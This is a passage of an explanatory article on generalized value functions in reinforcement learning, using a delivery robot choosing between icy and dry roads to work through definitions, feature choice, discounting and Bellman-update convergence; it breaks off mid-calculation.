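# Generalized value functions as descriptions of what a reinforcement-learning policy will do

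## What a generalized value function predicts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a board game, a warehouse or a city street, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in the long run. A trained agent can perform very well and still be hard to interpret. Its engineers can watch what it does next, but they usually cannot inspect its internals and find a description of what it will do later.

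A generalized value function (GVF), also called a general value function, predicts how much of a chosen quantity, such as energy used or damage taken, will accumulate if the agent takes a given action now and then acts as it normally would. People can choose quantities they understand, so a few of these predictions describe the agent's future behaviour in terms familiar to them.

### A robot at a junction

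*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a basic loop in which the agent passes its current state to a policy, the policy returns an action, and the environment responds with a new observation. The state is the agent's situation, an action is a move available in that state, and the policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. In the simplest setting, a Markov decision process, the agent observes the state fully, and the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action.

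A delivery robot carrying a parcel is at a junction, where it can choose an icy road or a dry one. Moving onto either road takes one step, and from then on the robot's policy is to keep driving. On the icy road, each step has a 0.6 probability of delivering the parcel, a 0.1 probability of a fall, and a 0.3 probability of leaving the robot still on the road. On the dry road, each step has a 0.5 probability of delivering the parcel and a 0.5 probability of leaving the robot still on the road. A delivery or a fall ends the trip. The designers set the reward at 10 for a delivery, −20 for a fall and −1 for every step, including the move onto the road.

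| State and action | Delivery | Fall | On the road next | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, take the icy road | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Junction, take the dry road | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Icy road, keep driving | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Dry road, keep driving | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 |

Most agents give later reward less weight than immediate reward, using a discount factor between 0 and 1. The robot's is 0.9, so a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its size and a reward two steps away for 0.81. The action value, or Q-value, is the expected discounted sum of future reward after taking an action in a state and then following the policy, where "expected" means averaged over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For the dry road, the sum is −1 for the move at the junction, plus 0.9 × 4 for the first step on the road, plus 0.81 × 0.5 × 4 for the second (the robot has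 a 0.5 chance of still driving), and so on. The total is about 5.5, compared with about 2.7 for the icy road. A greedy policy, which picks the action with the highest estimated value, takes the dry road.

Somebody who sees only the values 5.5 and 2.7 learns which road the robot will take but nothing about what will happen on it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) attributes this problem to compression, since a value function reduces the rewards of many possible trajectories, over an unlimited future, to one number. Very different futures can therefore have the same value. If the icy road were replaced with a perfectly safe but slow gravel road, where each step completes the delivery with probability 0.224 and otherwise leaves the robot on the road, the action value would still be 2.7. Yet the robot ends up on its side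 in about one in seven trips on the icy road and never does on the gravel road. The size of a value also means little by itself, because doubling every reward would raise the values to about 11 and 5.4 without changing how the robot drives.

An observer can learn somewhat more from a value function by varying its input than from a single reading. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes a counterfactual method in which the observer slightly alters an observed state and records how the predicted value changes. If the observer removed the ice from the robot's input, the predicted value might jump from 2.7. That would show that ice affects the estimate, but the observer would still have to guess whether the reason is falls or slower movement.

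### The definition

The remedy is to keep the machinery of the action value and change what goes into the sum. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, start from a list of features, each of them a quantity that depends on the state and the action:

$$F(s,a)=\langle f_1(s,a),\dots,f_n(s,a)\rangle$$

These are the outcome features (other authors call them cumulants or pseudo-rewards). Given a policy π and a discount factor γ, the GVF is the expected discounted sum of F after taking action *a* in state *s* and following π from then on:

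$$Q_F^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}F(s_t,a_t)\;\middle|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a,\;a_t=\pi(s_t)\text{ for }t\geq 1\right]$$

The result is a vector with one entry per feature. If the only feature is the reward and the discount is the agent's own, the GVF is the ordinary action value.

For the robot, let the features be steps, falls and deliveries, in that order. At the junction, F is (1, 0, 0) whichever road the robot takes. On the icy road it is (1, 0.1, 0.6), and on the dry road (1, 0, 0.5). Falls are random, so a feature that depends only on state and action must be the probability of a fall at that step. Ruggeri and colleagues let their outcome functions depend on the next state as well, which would make the falls feature 1 when the robot falls and 0 otherwise. Both versions average out to the same prediction.

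The sum starts with F(s, a) for the first action, so the move at the junction counts as a step, at full weight. The first action need not be one the policy would choose. The robot's greedy policy never takes the icy road, but that road still has a GVF, which is what would accumulate if the robot went that way once and then followed its policy. This makes it possible to compare the action the policy chooses with the alternatives.

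The vector keeps separate the quantities that the action value combines. Its falls entry is about 0.12 for the icy road and 0 for the dry road. The 0.12 is lower than the chance of falling, which is one in seven, or about 0.14, because discounting gives less weight to later falls.

GVFs can make similar predictions in industry. In *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction*, Yan, Sarabi and colleagues (2026) use them to predict how long a machine will run before it fails and which kind of failure will end its life, much like the predictions of the robot's steps and falls. They note that the failure-mode predictions are probabilities when the discount is 1 but need not be when it is lower. The machines take no actions, so these GVFs only predict a process that runs by itself.

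### Four functions and a definite answer

The name and the general form come from Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, a paper on a robot architecture made of many small learners that run in parallel, each responsible for one prediction or one goal. The aim was for a machine to hold knowledge about its world that it could also learn from its own raw experience, and *Horde* argues that value functions already had what was needed. An ordinary value function is the exact answer to a precise question about how much reward will follow if the agent acts in a certain way. The same kind of question can be asked about signals other than reward.

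A generalized value function predicts a total defined by four functions. The first is the policy that the agent is to follow. A pseudo-reward function gives the amount to add to the total at each step. A termination function gives the probability of stopping on arrival in each state, and a terminal pseudo-reward function gives a final amount to add on stopping. None of these has to relate to the agent's real task. For example, in a game with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, one can ask how many more moves the game will last. If the pseudo-reward is 1 for every move and the terminal pseudo-reward is 0, the expected total is the expected number of moves left.

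Termination here ends the count without affecting the world. In a race, for example, one can ask about everything up to the halfway mark, and the runners keep running past it. Sutton and colleagues also treat discounting as a constant chance of termination. A discount of 0.9 means a one-in-ten chance, after each step, that the count ends there. On this reading, the robot's 0.12 is exactly the probability that it falls before the count stops.

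The learned function is an attempt to answer the question. Sutton and colleagues call it accurate to the extent that its values match those of the mathematically defined value function. They add that the mismatch can rarely be measured exactly in practice. It is still well defined, whereas many other descriptions of an agent, such as "it is being cautious", have no comparable standard of accuracy. People tend to use the term GVF for both the true expected sum, which is a fact about the world and the policy, and a trained network's estimate of that sum, which may be wrong. The definition separates the two.

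Whether a GVF's prediction is accurate depends on the four functions that define it, and people's everyday description of the GVF is only an interpretation of those functions. For example, Sutton and colleagues used a GVF on a real wheeled robot to predict how much time it had before hitting an obstacle. They specified a policy that always drives forward, a pseudo-reward of 1 per time step, no terminal pseudo-reward, and termination as soon as the front infrared sensor's reading passed a fixed threshold. Strictly, the prediction is about the sensor reading. If the sensor missed a glass door, the robot could hit the door while the prediction remained accurate by its own definition.

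Later work usually defines a GVF by three parts. *Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability*, a perspective article on GVFs as a form of explanation, lists them as the cumulant, the policy and the discount. Leaving out a separate terminal amount loses little, because the cumulant can include it as a feature that is zero until the last step. The robot's falls and deliveries are both features of this kind.

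### One prediction for every state

The idea of predicting something other than reward predates the term "generalized value function" (GVF). Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced the successor representation to help a learner generalize from one state to another. It treats two states as alike to the extent that the same states tend to follow them. For each state, it predicts how often the agent will visit that state, with later visits discounted. In GVF terms, it has one outcome feature per state, an indicator that is 1 when the agent is in that state and 0 otherwise.

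This special case is in one sense the most complete, because other predictions can be computed from it. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024), a survey that covers both artificial agents and brains, shows that the value of an action can be found by multiplying the predicted visits to each state by the reward there and adding up the results. The same calculation works for other features. The robot falls on average once in every ten visits to the icy road, so its prediction of falls is one tenth of its predicted visits there. But a full list of predicted visits is readable only when there are few states, and Carvalho and colleagues note that keeping one becomes impractical when there are many. The usual solution is to predict a small set of features that many states share. The survey calls these predictions successor features, and formally they are a vector of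 GVFs. They are usually used to let an agent reuse what it has learned when the reward changes, but a person who wants to understand the agent would choose features that are easy to read.

The survey also uses a small maze to show how much such predictions depend on the policy. For the same maze and starting square, the predicted occupancy of one square on the shortest path to the goal is 0.66 under the optimal policy and 0.16 under a policy that moves at random. A GVF's prediction is therefore incomplete unless the policy is stated with it.

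Carvalho and colleagues also distinguish between a predictive model, which can be run forward to answer almost any question about the future given enough computing time, and a predictive representation, which stores the answers to certain questions in advance. GVFs are predictive representations. Their answers are quick to look up, but they cover only the questions someone chose beforehand. For example, predictions of steps, falls and deliveries alone are not enough to work out how often the robot will brake.

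### Describing and explaining

The falls entries, 0.12 against 0, don't show that the robot takes the dry road to avoid falls. GVFs depend on the policy, the features, the discount and the way the world responds, and the robot's reward doesn't appear in their definition. Imagine a second robot with the same reward except that falling carries no penalty. Its action values are 5.5 for the dry road and 5.2 for the icy one, so it also takes the dry road. Because it behaves identically, its GVFs are identical to the first robot's. But a fall lowers its return only because it then fails to deliver the parcel, whereas the first robot chose the dry road mainly because of the large penalty for falling.

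Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish an agent's behaviour from the outcomes of that behaviour, and both from predictions of those outcomes. An outside observer can make such predictions using information that the agent ignores. In their example, a self-driving car steers by road signs, following the direction on each sign and ignoring the distance printed beside it. An observer can use the distance to predict correctly how far the car still has to go, but it would be a mistake to cite that distance as a reason the car turned right.

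A second "why" question concerns the prediction rather than the action. *Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability* observes that the cumulant, policy and discount make clear what a prediction is about, but don't explain why the estimate has the value it does. That reason is easy to trace when the estimate is a weighted sum of the inputs and hard to trace when a deep network produces it. A person can therefore know precisely what the falls prediction means without knowing why the network's estimate is 0.12.

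The description is just as useful to someone who wants to know what the robot will do, perhaps to decide whether to let it out on a frosty morning, and the robot's reasons may not matter much for that purpose. Lin and colleagues point out that the difference between two actions' GVFs may show how their futures differ, but is not necessarily a sound explanation of why the agent preferred one, since it may never have consulted those GVFs. They address this by building an agent that has to consult them.

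## Choosing what to predict, over what time and for which policy

Computing a GVF requires choosing which outcome features to add up, how quickly later steps lose weight, and which policy the agent will follow. Each choice changes what the resulting number means.

### Outcomes along the way and at the end

Lin and colleagues' general procedure for choosing outcome features starts from the rewards. In episodic tasks, such as games or deliveries, some rewards arrive only at the end and others along the way, and a policy's value usually depends on both. The researchers therefore include terminal features, which record how the episode ended, and pre-terminal features, which they take from the variables in the state description or the reward function. The delivery robot's falls and deliveries are terminal features, and its steps are a pre-terminal one.

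If a variable has only a few possible values, each value can have its own 0-or-1 indicator. If a continuous variable such as speed or tilt has a few regions that mean something to people, each region can have its own indicator, and the GVF then measures how much time the agent will spend there. The alternative for a continuous variable is a delta feature, which is the change in the variable from one step to the next.

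Lin and colleagues tested these kinds of features in three games. In Cart Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. In Lunar Lander, it fires a spacecraft's engines to land on a target. Tug of War is a two-player strategy game they built inside StarCraft II. Each player has two bases and buys three types of military unit in 30-second waves. The first player to destroy an enemy base wins. If no base has fallen after 40 waves, the owner of the weakest base loses.

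| Feature set | Along the way | At the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, indicators | Two regions each for cart position, cart velocity, pole angle and the pole's angular velocity | The same eight | 8 |
| Cart Pole, deltas | Changes to the left and to the right in the same four variables | Cart left the track on the left or right; pole fell to the left or right | 12 |
| Lunar Lander, deltas | Distance to goal, velocity, tilt, left leg in place, right leg in place, main engine use, side engine use | Safe landing | 8 |
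| Tug of War, small set | Damage to each of the four bases by each of the three unit types | Which of the four bases is weakest; whether the game reached wave 40 | 17 |

Indicators suit Cart Pole because its variables have natural safe and unsafe regions, and a well-balanced pole never leaves the safe ones. Lunar Lander has no such regions. Lin and colleagues trained a version with each continuous variable divided into eight equal bins, to show that the agent could still learn, but used the delta version for their explanations. A prediction of time spent in the fifth of eight velocity bins would mean little to most people. Damage in Tug of War has no natural regions either, so they encoded it only as deltas. Deltas work especially well for quantities that only accumulate, such as damage, because there are no decreases to cancel out the increases.

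A larger Tug of War set has 131 features. It adds the damage that each unit type does to each other type, the units that survive in each part of the map, the units produced and both players' money. These features describe a battle in much more detail, but 131 numbers are too many to take in at a glance. At the other extreme, the reward alone would be enough to compute the action value, but it would not describe what happens in the battle. Lin and colleagues look for sets between these extremes, with features that people recognise and that together give the agent enough information to choose well.

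### Reward components as a ready-made set

Sometimes the reward function already provides a suitable set of quantities to predict. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, split the reward into meaningful parts and predict each part separately. The robot's reward splits into 10 per delivery, −20 per fall and −1 per step. For the icy road, the three predictions are about 7.4, −2.5 and −2.2, which add up to the action value of 2.7.

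If a reward is a sum of parts, the predictions for those parts add up to the action value, provided that they all share its policy and discount. Every part is measured in reward points, so a person can easily see which matters most. In Lunar Lander, Juozapaitis and colleagues separated the penalty for crashing, the bonus for landing and the penalty for using fuel from the "shaping" rewards, which designers add to guide learning. They also split the shaping rewards into angle, leg contact, distance and velocity. To the researchers' surprise, the shaping rewards almost entirely determined the trained agents' choices, even near the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most.

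Known limits on a component also make some errors easy to spot. A penalty can never add up to a positive number, yet one learning method predicted large positive totals for the velocity penalty. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced the error to the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights. Early in training, the optimizer had produced small positive values, which later updates amplified. The mistake would have been hard to notice if the components had been combined into a single value.

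According to *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), reward decomposition began as a way to speed up learning. Juozapaitis and colleagues turned it into a method of explanation. Saulières's *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which reviews more than 250 papers, places it among the methods that explain an agent's choice of a single action. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) extends it to actor-critic agents, which learn a policy and a value estimate together, and uses the separate value estimates for each reward component to find out why training goes wrong.

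Reward components cover only what the designers chose to reward. The Tug of War agent receives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so its reward has no components that would describe the course of a battle. The robot's reward doesn't include noise, so residents couldn't use its components to predict how loud the deliveries will be.

### Reading the units

GVF totals are easy to misread because they are discounted. An indicator that is 1 at every step forever has a total of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. With that discount, a prediction of 63 for "cart in the safe region" could mean that the cart will stay there for 100 steps, then leave and never return, or that it will be there about 63% of the time indefinitely. Multiplying the total by 1 − γ gives the share of discounted time, here 0.63, which is often easier to read.

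A terminal indicator is 1 at most once, so its discounted total depends on both how likely the event is and how soon it will come. With a discount of 0.99, a landing that is certain but 100 steps away has a prediction of about 0.37, the same as an immediate landing with a 37% chance of success. Tug of War largely avoids this problem because its discount is 0.9999 and a game has at most 40 decisions. Even an event at the last decision keeps 99.6% of its weight, so people can read the predictions of how the game will end as probabilities.

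Delta features are the easiest to misread. Lin and colleagues interpret their totals as the future change in the variable, but this is exact only without discounting. Let *x*ₜ be the variable's level at step *t*, so that the feature at that step is *x*ₜ₊₁ − *x*ₜ. If the level stays within fixed bounds, the discounted sum is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}(x_{t+1}-x_t)=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}x_t-\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}x_t=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}x_t-x_0$$

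Each future level appears in the sum twice, with weight γᵗ⁻¹ when the variable arrives at it and weight −γᵗ when the variable moves on. Its net weight is (1 − γ)γᵗ⁻¹, and these weights add up to 1 over all future steps. The sum is therefore a weighted average of the future levels, with the most weight on the nearest ones, minus the present level. If the episode ends, the final level counts as if it lasted forever. The GVF is the expected value of this sum.

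For example, suppose a road climbs 10 metres in the robot's first step, stays level in the second and drops 10 metres in the third. The robot's final change in height is 0. With a discount of 0.9, the delta total is 10 − 0.81 × 10, or 1.9. The other side of the equation gives the same answer, because the robot is at 10 metres for two steps, with weights of 0.1 and 0.09. The 1.9 is a fair summary of how much higher than now the robot will be over the next few steps, but it is not the final gain in height.

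### How far ahead the prediction looks

The discount γ sets the time span of the prediction, which is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, with no sharp cut-off. If discounting represents a constant chance of stopping at each step, 1/(1 − γ) is also the average number of steps counted.

| Discount | Total of an always-on indicator | Weight of an event 10 steps away | Weight of an event 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
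| 0.9 | 10 | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 0.999 | 0.99 |

A reader also needs to know how long a step lasts to convert steps into time. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that answers questions about a controller for four connected water tanks. The controller acts every 20 seconds with a discount of 0.9, so its values mostly concern about the next 200 seconds of a run that lasts 8,000 seconds. In Tug of War, each step is a whole 30-second wave.

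The discount for a prediction doesn't have to match the one for the reward. Lin and colleagues define the two separately, although they set them equal in every experiment. A city deciding whether to allow the robot on icy roads would probably care about a fall at any point in the trip, so it would choose a discount of 1. That works here because every trip ends. The falls prediction for the icy road would then be 0.14 instead of 0.12. With a discount of 0.5 it would be 0.06, even though the road would be no safer.

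GVFs can also predict different features over different time spans. In the machine-failure predictions of Yan and colleagues, each GVF has its own feature and its own discount. Several GVFs can predict one signal over different spans at once, which Murphy calls "nexting". The robot could have one prediction of falls for the next few steps and another for the whole trip, though each added span gives people another number to read.

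### The greedy policy or the exploring one

While learning, an agent usually takes occasional random actions to explore. At the end of training, Lin and colleagues' agents still acted at random 1% of the time in Lunar Lander, 5% in Cart Pole and 10% in Tug of War. After training, people usually switch this exploration off and run the greedy policy. Predictions about the exploring policy then describe a different policy from the one in use.

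The difference can be large where mistakes do serious harm. Suppose the robot could also brake hard on the icy road, which would make it fall half the time and otherwise leave it on the road. The greedy policy never brakes, so its falls prediction stays at 0.12. An exploring policy that braked on 5% of steps would have a prediction of 0.15. Each number is correct for its own policy, but only the prediction for the policy the robot follows in use describes how it will behave around residents.

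Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that several earlier methods describe the wrong policy. One, drSARSA, learns the component values of the exploring policy rather than the greedy one. Eliminating exploration would not solve this, because an explanation also needs accurate predictions for actions the agent doesn't prefer, and the agent has to try those actions to learn about them. The mismatch did little harm in Cliffworld, their small grid game, where the values from a neural-network version of drSARSA were very close to the exact ones for the greedy policy, although the agent was still exploring 10% of the time.

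Another method, HRA, did much worse because it learns each component as if the agent would pursue only that component from then on. In Cliffworld, reaching the treasure ends the episode. An HRA agent directly below the treasure kept walking into a wall until time ran out. Its gold prediction was for a policy that collects the gold next, and its treasure prediction was for a policy that goes straight to the treasure. No single policy would do both, but hitting the wall seemed to keep both rewards available, whereas moving up would bring only the treasure. Juozapaitis and colleagues fix this with drQ, which learns every component for the same policy, the one that is greedy for the total.

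### Should people choose the features?

People who knew the task well designed most of the feature sets above. In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) criticise this approach in a closely related field, where agents choose actions based on human-readable concepts such as "the door is open". They argue that choosing concepts by hand takes expertise and time, becomes harder as the number of candidates grows and does not guarantee good performance. *GRAIL* (2026) adds that hand-written definitions transfer poorly, since even "left" can mean different things in different games. A hand-made set also reflects its designer's guesses about what matters, so behaviours that differ only in other respects will look the same.

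Lin and colleagues anticipated the objection that meaningful features take effort to obtain. They argue that without such features, explanations have to rely on raw perception, for instance on heat maps that mark the important parts of an image, and people have to guess what those parts mean. They add that in many applications the features already exist or take reasonable effort to obtain. Their own games are examples, because the simulator already stores the lander's tilt and the damage to each base. A robot on a real street has no such record and would need sensors, and perhaps a trained detector, to register that it had fallen.

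Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, avoid choosing features by giving every combination of state and action its own indicator. Blackjack has few states, so the predictions fit into a small chart. For continuous states, they suggest grouping similar states, which requires someone to decide what counts as similar.

Other researchers learn the features during training. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) learns to split the reward into parts so that pursuing one part doesn't collect another. Murphy describes a design in which a "question network" produces features and discounts and an "answer network" makes the corresponding predictions. Training adjusts the questions so that answering them helps the agent with its main task. *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (2026) applies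 the same idea to trading. These questions can be very useful to the agent, but nothing in the training makes them readable to people.

Raman and colleagues keep the concepts readable by selecting them from a list. Their algorithm treats a concept as relevant if, without it, the agent would confuse states that call for different actions. For the robot, "ice ahead" would qualify if it changed which road is better. The algorithm looks for a small set of concepts such that any two states that look alike under those concepts have similar action values. It beat the best of three simpler selection methods in four of five environments, by 5% to 159%. On a bird-recognition dataset with 312 attributes, it picked exactly the 112 that people had selected by hand, but so did a method that chose the attributes that vary most.

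The method's guarantee is weak. It limits the lost value to 2/(1 − γ)² times the largest difference in action values between states that look alike, and that factor is 20,000 when the discount is 0.99. In the reinforcement learning tests, the candidate concepts also came from thresholds on variables that the researchers had already picked, so the algorithm only automated the selection from those candidates. More importantly, the concepts that help an agent act are not always the ones people want predictions about. For the robot, the method would never select noise, because noise has no effect on the reward.

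Language models can supply the vocabulary. *GRAIL* uses one to write a first definition of each concept, which guides the agent as it learns what the concept means in a particular game. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes iTRACE, a system that automates more of the work. It shows images of a game to a model that handles both pictures and text, asks 50 times which features matter and takes the majority answer. For a skiing game, the answer included the positions of the skier, the next gate and the nearest tree, and the skier's sideways speed. A second model then writes 50 programs to extract these features from images. The system discards any that crash or give constant output, and keeps the version that the most programs agree on.

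Programs can agree and still be wrong, and the models sometimes misidentified the skier as decoration. The final step trains a fast network to imitate the chosen program. The network's reported accuracy, above 95% on most yes-or-no features, measures agreement with that program, so an error in the program would pass into the network without lowering the score. *CDE* (2025) treats the output of such models more cautiously, as noisy guidance for learning. The skiing features are also inputs to a policy, though a GVF could just as well predict them.

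TalkToAgent is the closest of these systems to a GVF designer. Kim and colleagues give a language model the code of the reward function, and the model identifies the meaningful components and rewrites the code to return each one separately. The system then predicts each component's future total by simulation. With its best setup, it matched 97.5% of 90 test questions to the right kind of explanation, but Kim and colleagues did not score how well it split the reward. The split was also easy, because the water-tank reward is a sum of two tracking errors and a penalty for abrupt changes.

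A program could check that the components of such a split add up to the original reward at every step, but a person or another model still has to check that the names fit. The language models in these 2025 tests are well behind current ones, so their mistakes are weak evidence of how reliable the approach would be today. Better models could also propose features that go beyond the reward, if told who the description is for. From the robot's reward code alone, a model could recover steps, falls and deliveries, but it would have no basis for including noise unless the residents asked for noise predictions.

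## Computing the predictions by repeated Bellman updates

The robot's designers can calculate its GVFs exactly from the probabilities for its two roads, without any test drives. The same is true for any agent whose designers know the transition probabilities, meaning how likely each next state is after each action. If they don't know these probabilities, the agent has to learn its predictions from experience.

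The calculation uses a relation between one step and the next. The total over the whole future is what accumulates now, plus the discounted total from the next step on. Lin and colleagues turn this relation into an update rule, the Bellman GVF operator, which takes any guess Q at the predictions and returns a new one:

$$B_F^{\pi}[Q](s,a)=F(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,Q(s',\pi(s'))$$

F(s, a) holds the outcome features of the present step. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state s′. The policy picks action π(s′) in that next state, and Q(s′, π(s′)) is the current estimate of what will accumulate from there. The sum averages this estimate over all next states, and γ discounts the average because the next state is one step ahead. If the policy is random, the update also averages over the actions the policy might pick.

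The same formula updates steps, falls and deliveries together. Once a trip has ended, every prediction is 0.

### The two roads, sweep by sweep

A sweep applies the operator once to every state and action. Suppose the engineers start by guessing 0 everywhere. On the icy road, the first sweep gives 1 expected step, which is the present one. The robot has a 0.3 chance of still being on the road after that step, so the second sweep gives 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 1 = 1.27. The third gives 1 + 0.27 × 1.27 = 1.343.

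| Sweep | Steps, on the icy road | Steps, on the dry road | Steps, icy action at junction | Steps, dry action at junction | Falls, icy action at junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.27 | 1.45 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 1.343 | 1.653 | 2.143 | 2.305 | 0.114 |
| 4 | 1.363 | 1.744 | 2.209 | 2.487 | 0.121 |
| Limit | 1.370 | 1.818 | 2.233 | 2.636 | 0.123 |

Each sweep carries information back by one step. After the first sweep, the prediction at the junction includes no falls, because the robot cannot fall while moving onto the road. The risk of falling on the ice enters that prediction on the second sweep. If the starting guess is 0, the numbers after *k* sweeps are exactly the discounted totals for the first *k* steps. So the two roads tie at 1.9 after two sweeps, because the robot takes at least two steps on either road.

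This example is small enough to solve for the limits directly, without sweeps. On the icy road, the expected number of steps *x* satisfies *x* = 1 + 0.27*x*, so *x* = 1/0.73, or 1.370. The predictions for falls and deliveries are 0.1/0.73 and 0.6/0.73. On the dry road, the divisor is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 instead of 0.73.

| State and action | Steps | Falls | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icy road, keep driving | 1.370 | 0.137 | 0.822 |
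| Dry road, keep driving | 1.818 | 0 | 0.909 |
| Junction, take the icy road | 2.233 | 0.123 | 0.740 |
| Junction, take the dry road | 2.636 | 0 | 0.818 |

One more update computes the junction rows from the road rows. For the icy action, the expected number of steps is 1 + 0.9 × 1.370, and the expected number of falls is 0.9 × 0.137.

### Why any starting guess works

Take two different guesses, Q₁ and Q₂, and let *d* be the largest difference between them for any state, action and feature. Now apply the operator to both and subtract. F(s, a) is the same in each, so it cancels:

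$$B_F^{\pi}[Q_1](s,a)-B_F^{\pi}[Q_2](s,a)=\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\big[Q_1(s',\pi(s'))-Q_2(s',\pi(s'))\big]$$

Every difference inside the brackets is at most *d* in size. The probabilities add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of these differences and is also at most *d* in size. The new guesses differ by γ times this average, which is at most γ*d*.

The true GVF satisfies the relation between one step and the next, so a sweep leaves it unchanged. If Q₂ is the true GVF, then *d* is the largest error in Q₁, and each sweep cuts that error to at most γ times its previous size. With γ below 1, the error goes to 0 from any starting guess. The true GVF is also the only function that a sweep leaves unchanged, because a sweep brings any two different guesses closer together and so must change at least one of them.

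An operator with this shrinking property is called a contraction. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives the same proof for predictions of reward, and the proof does not depend on what the feature measures. *CertRL* (2020) presents a version that the proof-checking program Coq has verified.

γ is only the slowest possible rate. The errors in the icy road's step count are 1.370 at the start and then 0.370, 0.100, 0.027 and 0.007, so each is 0.27 times the one before. They shrink faster than 0.9 because seven in ten steps on the ice end the trip, and the prediction for a finished trip is already correct.

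### How many sweeps, and how much error

After *k* sweeps, the largest error is at most γᵏ times that of the starting guess. If every feature lies between 0 and 1 and the starting guess is 0, the initial error is at most 1/(1 − γ), so the error after *k* sweeps is at most γᵏ/(1 − γ). Ruggeri and colleagues derive the same bound for a prediction that includes only a fixed number of future steps. The bounds agree because *k* sweeps from 0 include exactly the first *k* steps.

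To bring the largest error down to a target ε, Chen and colleagues show that the number of sweeps need not exceed

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\text{starting error}}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

They state this for a method that searches for the best policy, but the proof uses only the contraction, so it applies here too. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, but the limit rises steeply as the discount γ approaches 1. Starting from 0 and aiming for an error of 0.01, the limit is about 70 sweeps when γ is 0.9, about 920 when it is 0.99 and about 138,000 when it is 0.9999.

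Tasks that end soon need far fewer sweeps. The robot's predictions are all within 0.01 of the exact values after eight sweeps. Tug of War has a discount of 0.9999 but at most 40 decisions per game, so 40 sweeps starting from predictions of 0 would give the exact answer, if a computer could sweep through all of the game's states. When a task has a fixed last step, the computer needs only a single pass if it starts with the states at that step and works backwards.

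Engineers also need to know when to stop updating, but they can't measure the error directly without knowing the correct values. *Inside madupite* (Gargiani, Sieber and colleagues, 2025), a paper on software for very large decision problems, instead uses the change that one more update would make. Because the update is a contraction, if the largest change is *c*, the current error is at most c/(1 − γ). After four sweeps of the robot's table, the next sweep changes each entry by at most 0.082, so no entry can be off by more than 0.82. The largest error is actually 0.149. The same change allows for a larger error when the discount is closer to 1. With γ at 0.9999, a sweep that changes each entry by at most 0.001 could still leave an error of 10.

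If each sweep is off by at most ε, the error after a sweep is at most γ times the previous error plus ε. The errors from all the sweeps therefore add up to at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ). Lin and colleagues use this bound to prove that a simple version of their learning method converges.

For example, suppose the computer rounds every result to two decimals, which adds an error of up to 0.005 per sweep. The dry road's step count rises to 1.81 and stays there, because 1 + 0.45 × 1.81 = 1.8145 rounds back to 1.81. The true value is 1.818, so the final error is 0.008, which is larger than any single rounding error but well below the guaranteed limit of 0.05.

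The same limit also applies when the feature is wrong. If the chance of a fall on each icy step were 0.11 instead of 0.10, with deliveries correspondingly less likely, the falls prediction on that road would be 0.151 instead of 0.137. An error of 0.01 in the feature thus becomes an error of 0.014 in the prediction, and the increase would be greater if the trip were less likely to end at each step.

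### Solving for everything at once

The relation between one step and the next gives one equation for each combination of state and action. Since the policy is fixed, these equations are linear, and a computer can solve them directly. Let F be a table with a row for each combination and a column for each feature, and let P^π hold the probabilities of moving from one combination to the next under the policy. Then

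$$Q=F+\gamma P^{\pi}Q\quad\Longrightarrow\quad Q=(I-\gamma P^{\pi})^{-1}F$$

where I is the identity matrix. Chen and colleagues show that the inverse always exists when γ is below 1, and that it equals I + γP^π + γ²(P^π)² + …, in which each further term adds the contribution of one more step.

For the robot, with the rows in the order junction-icy, junction-dry, icy road and dry road, the calculation is

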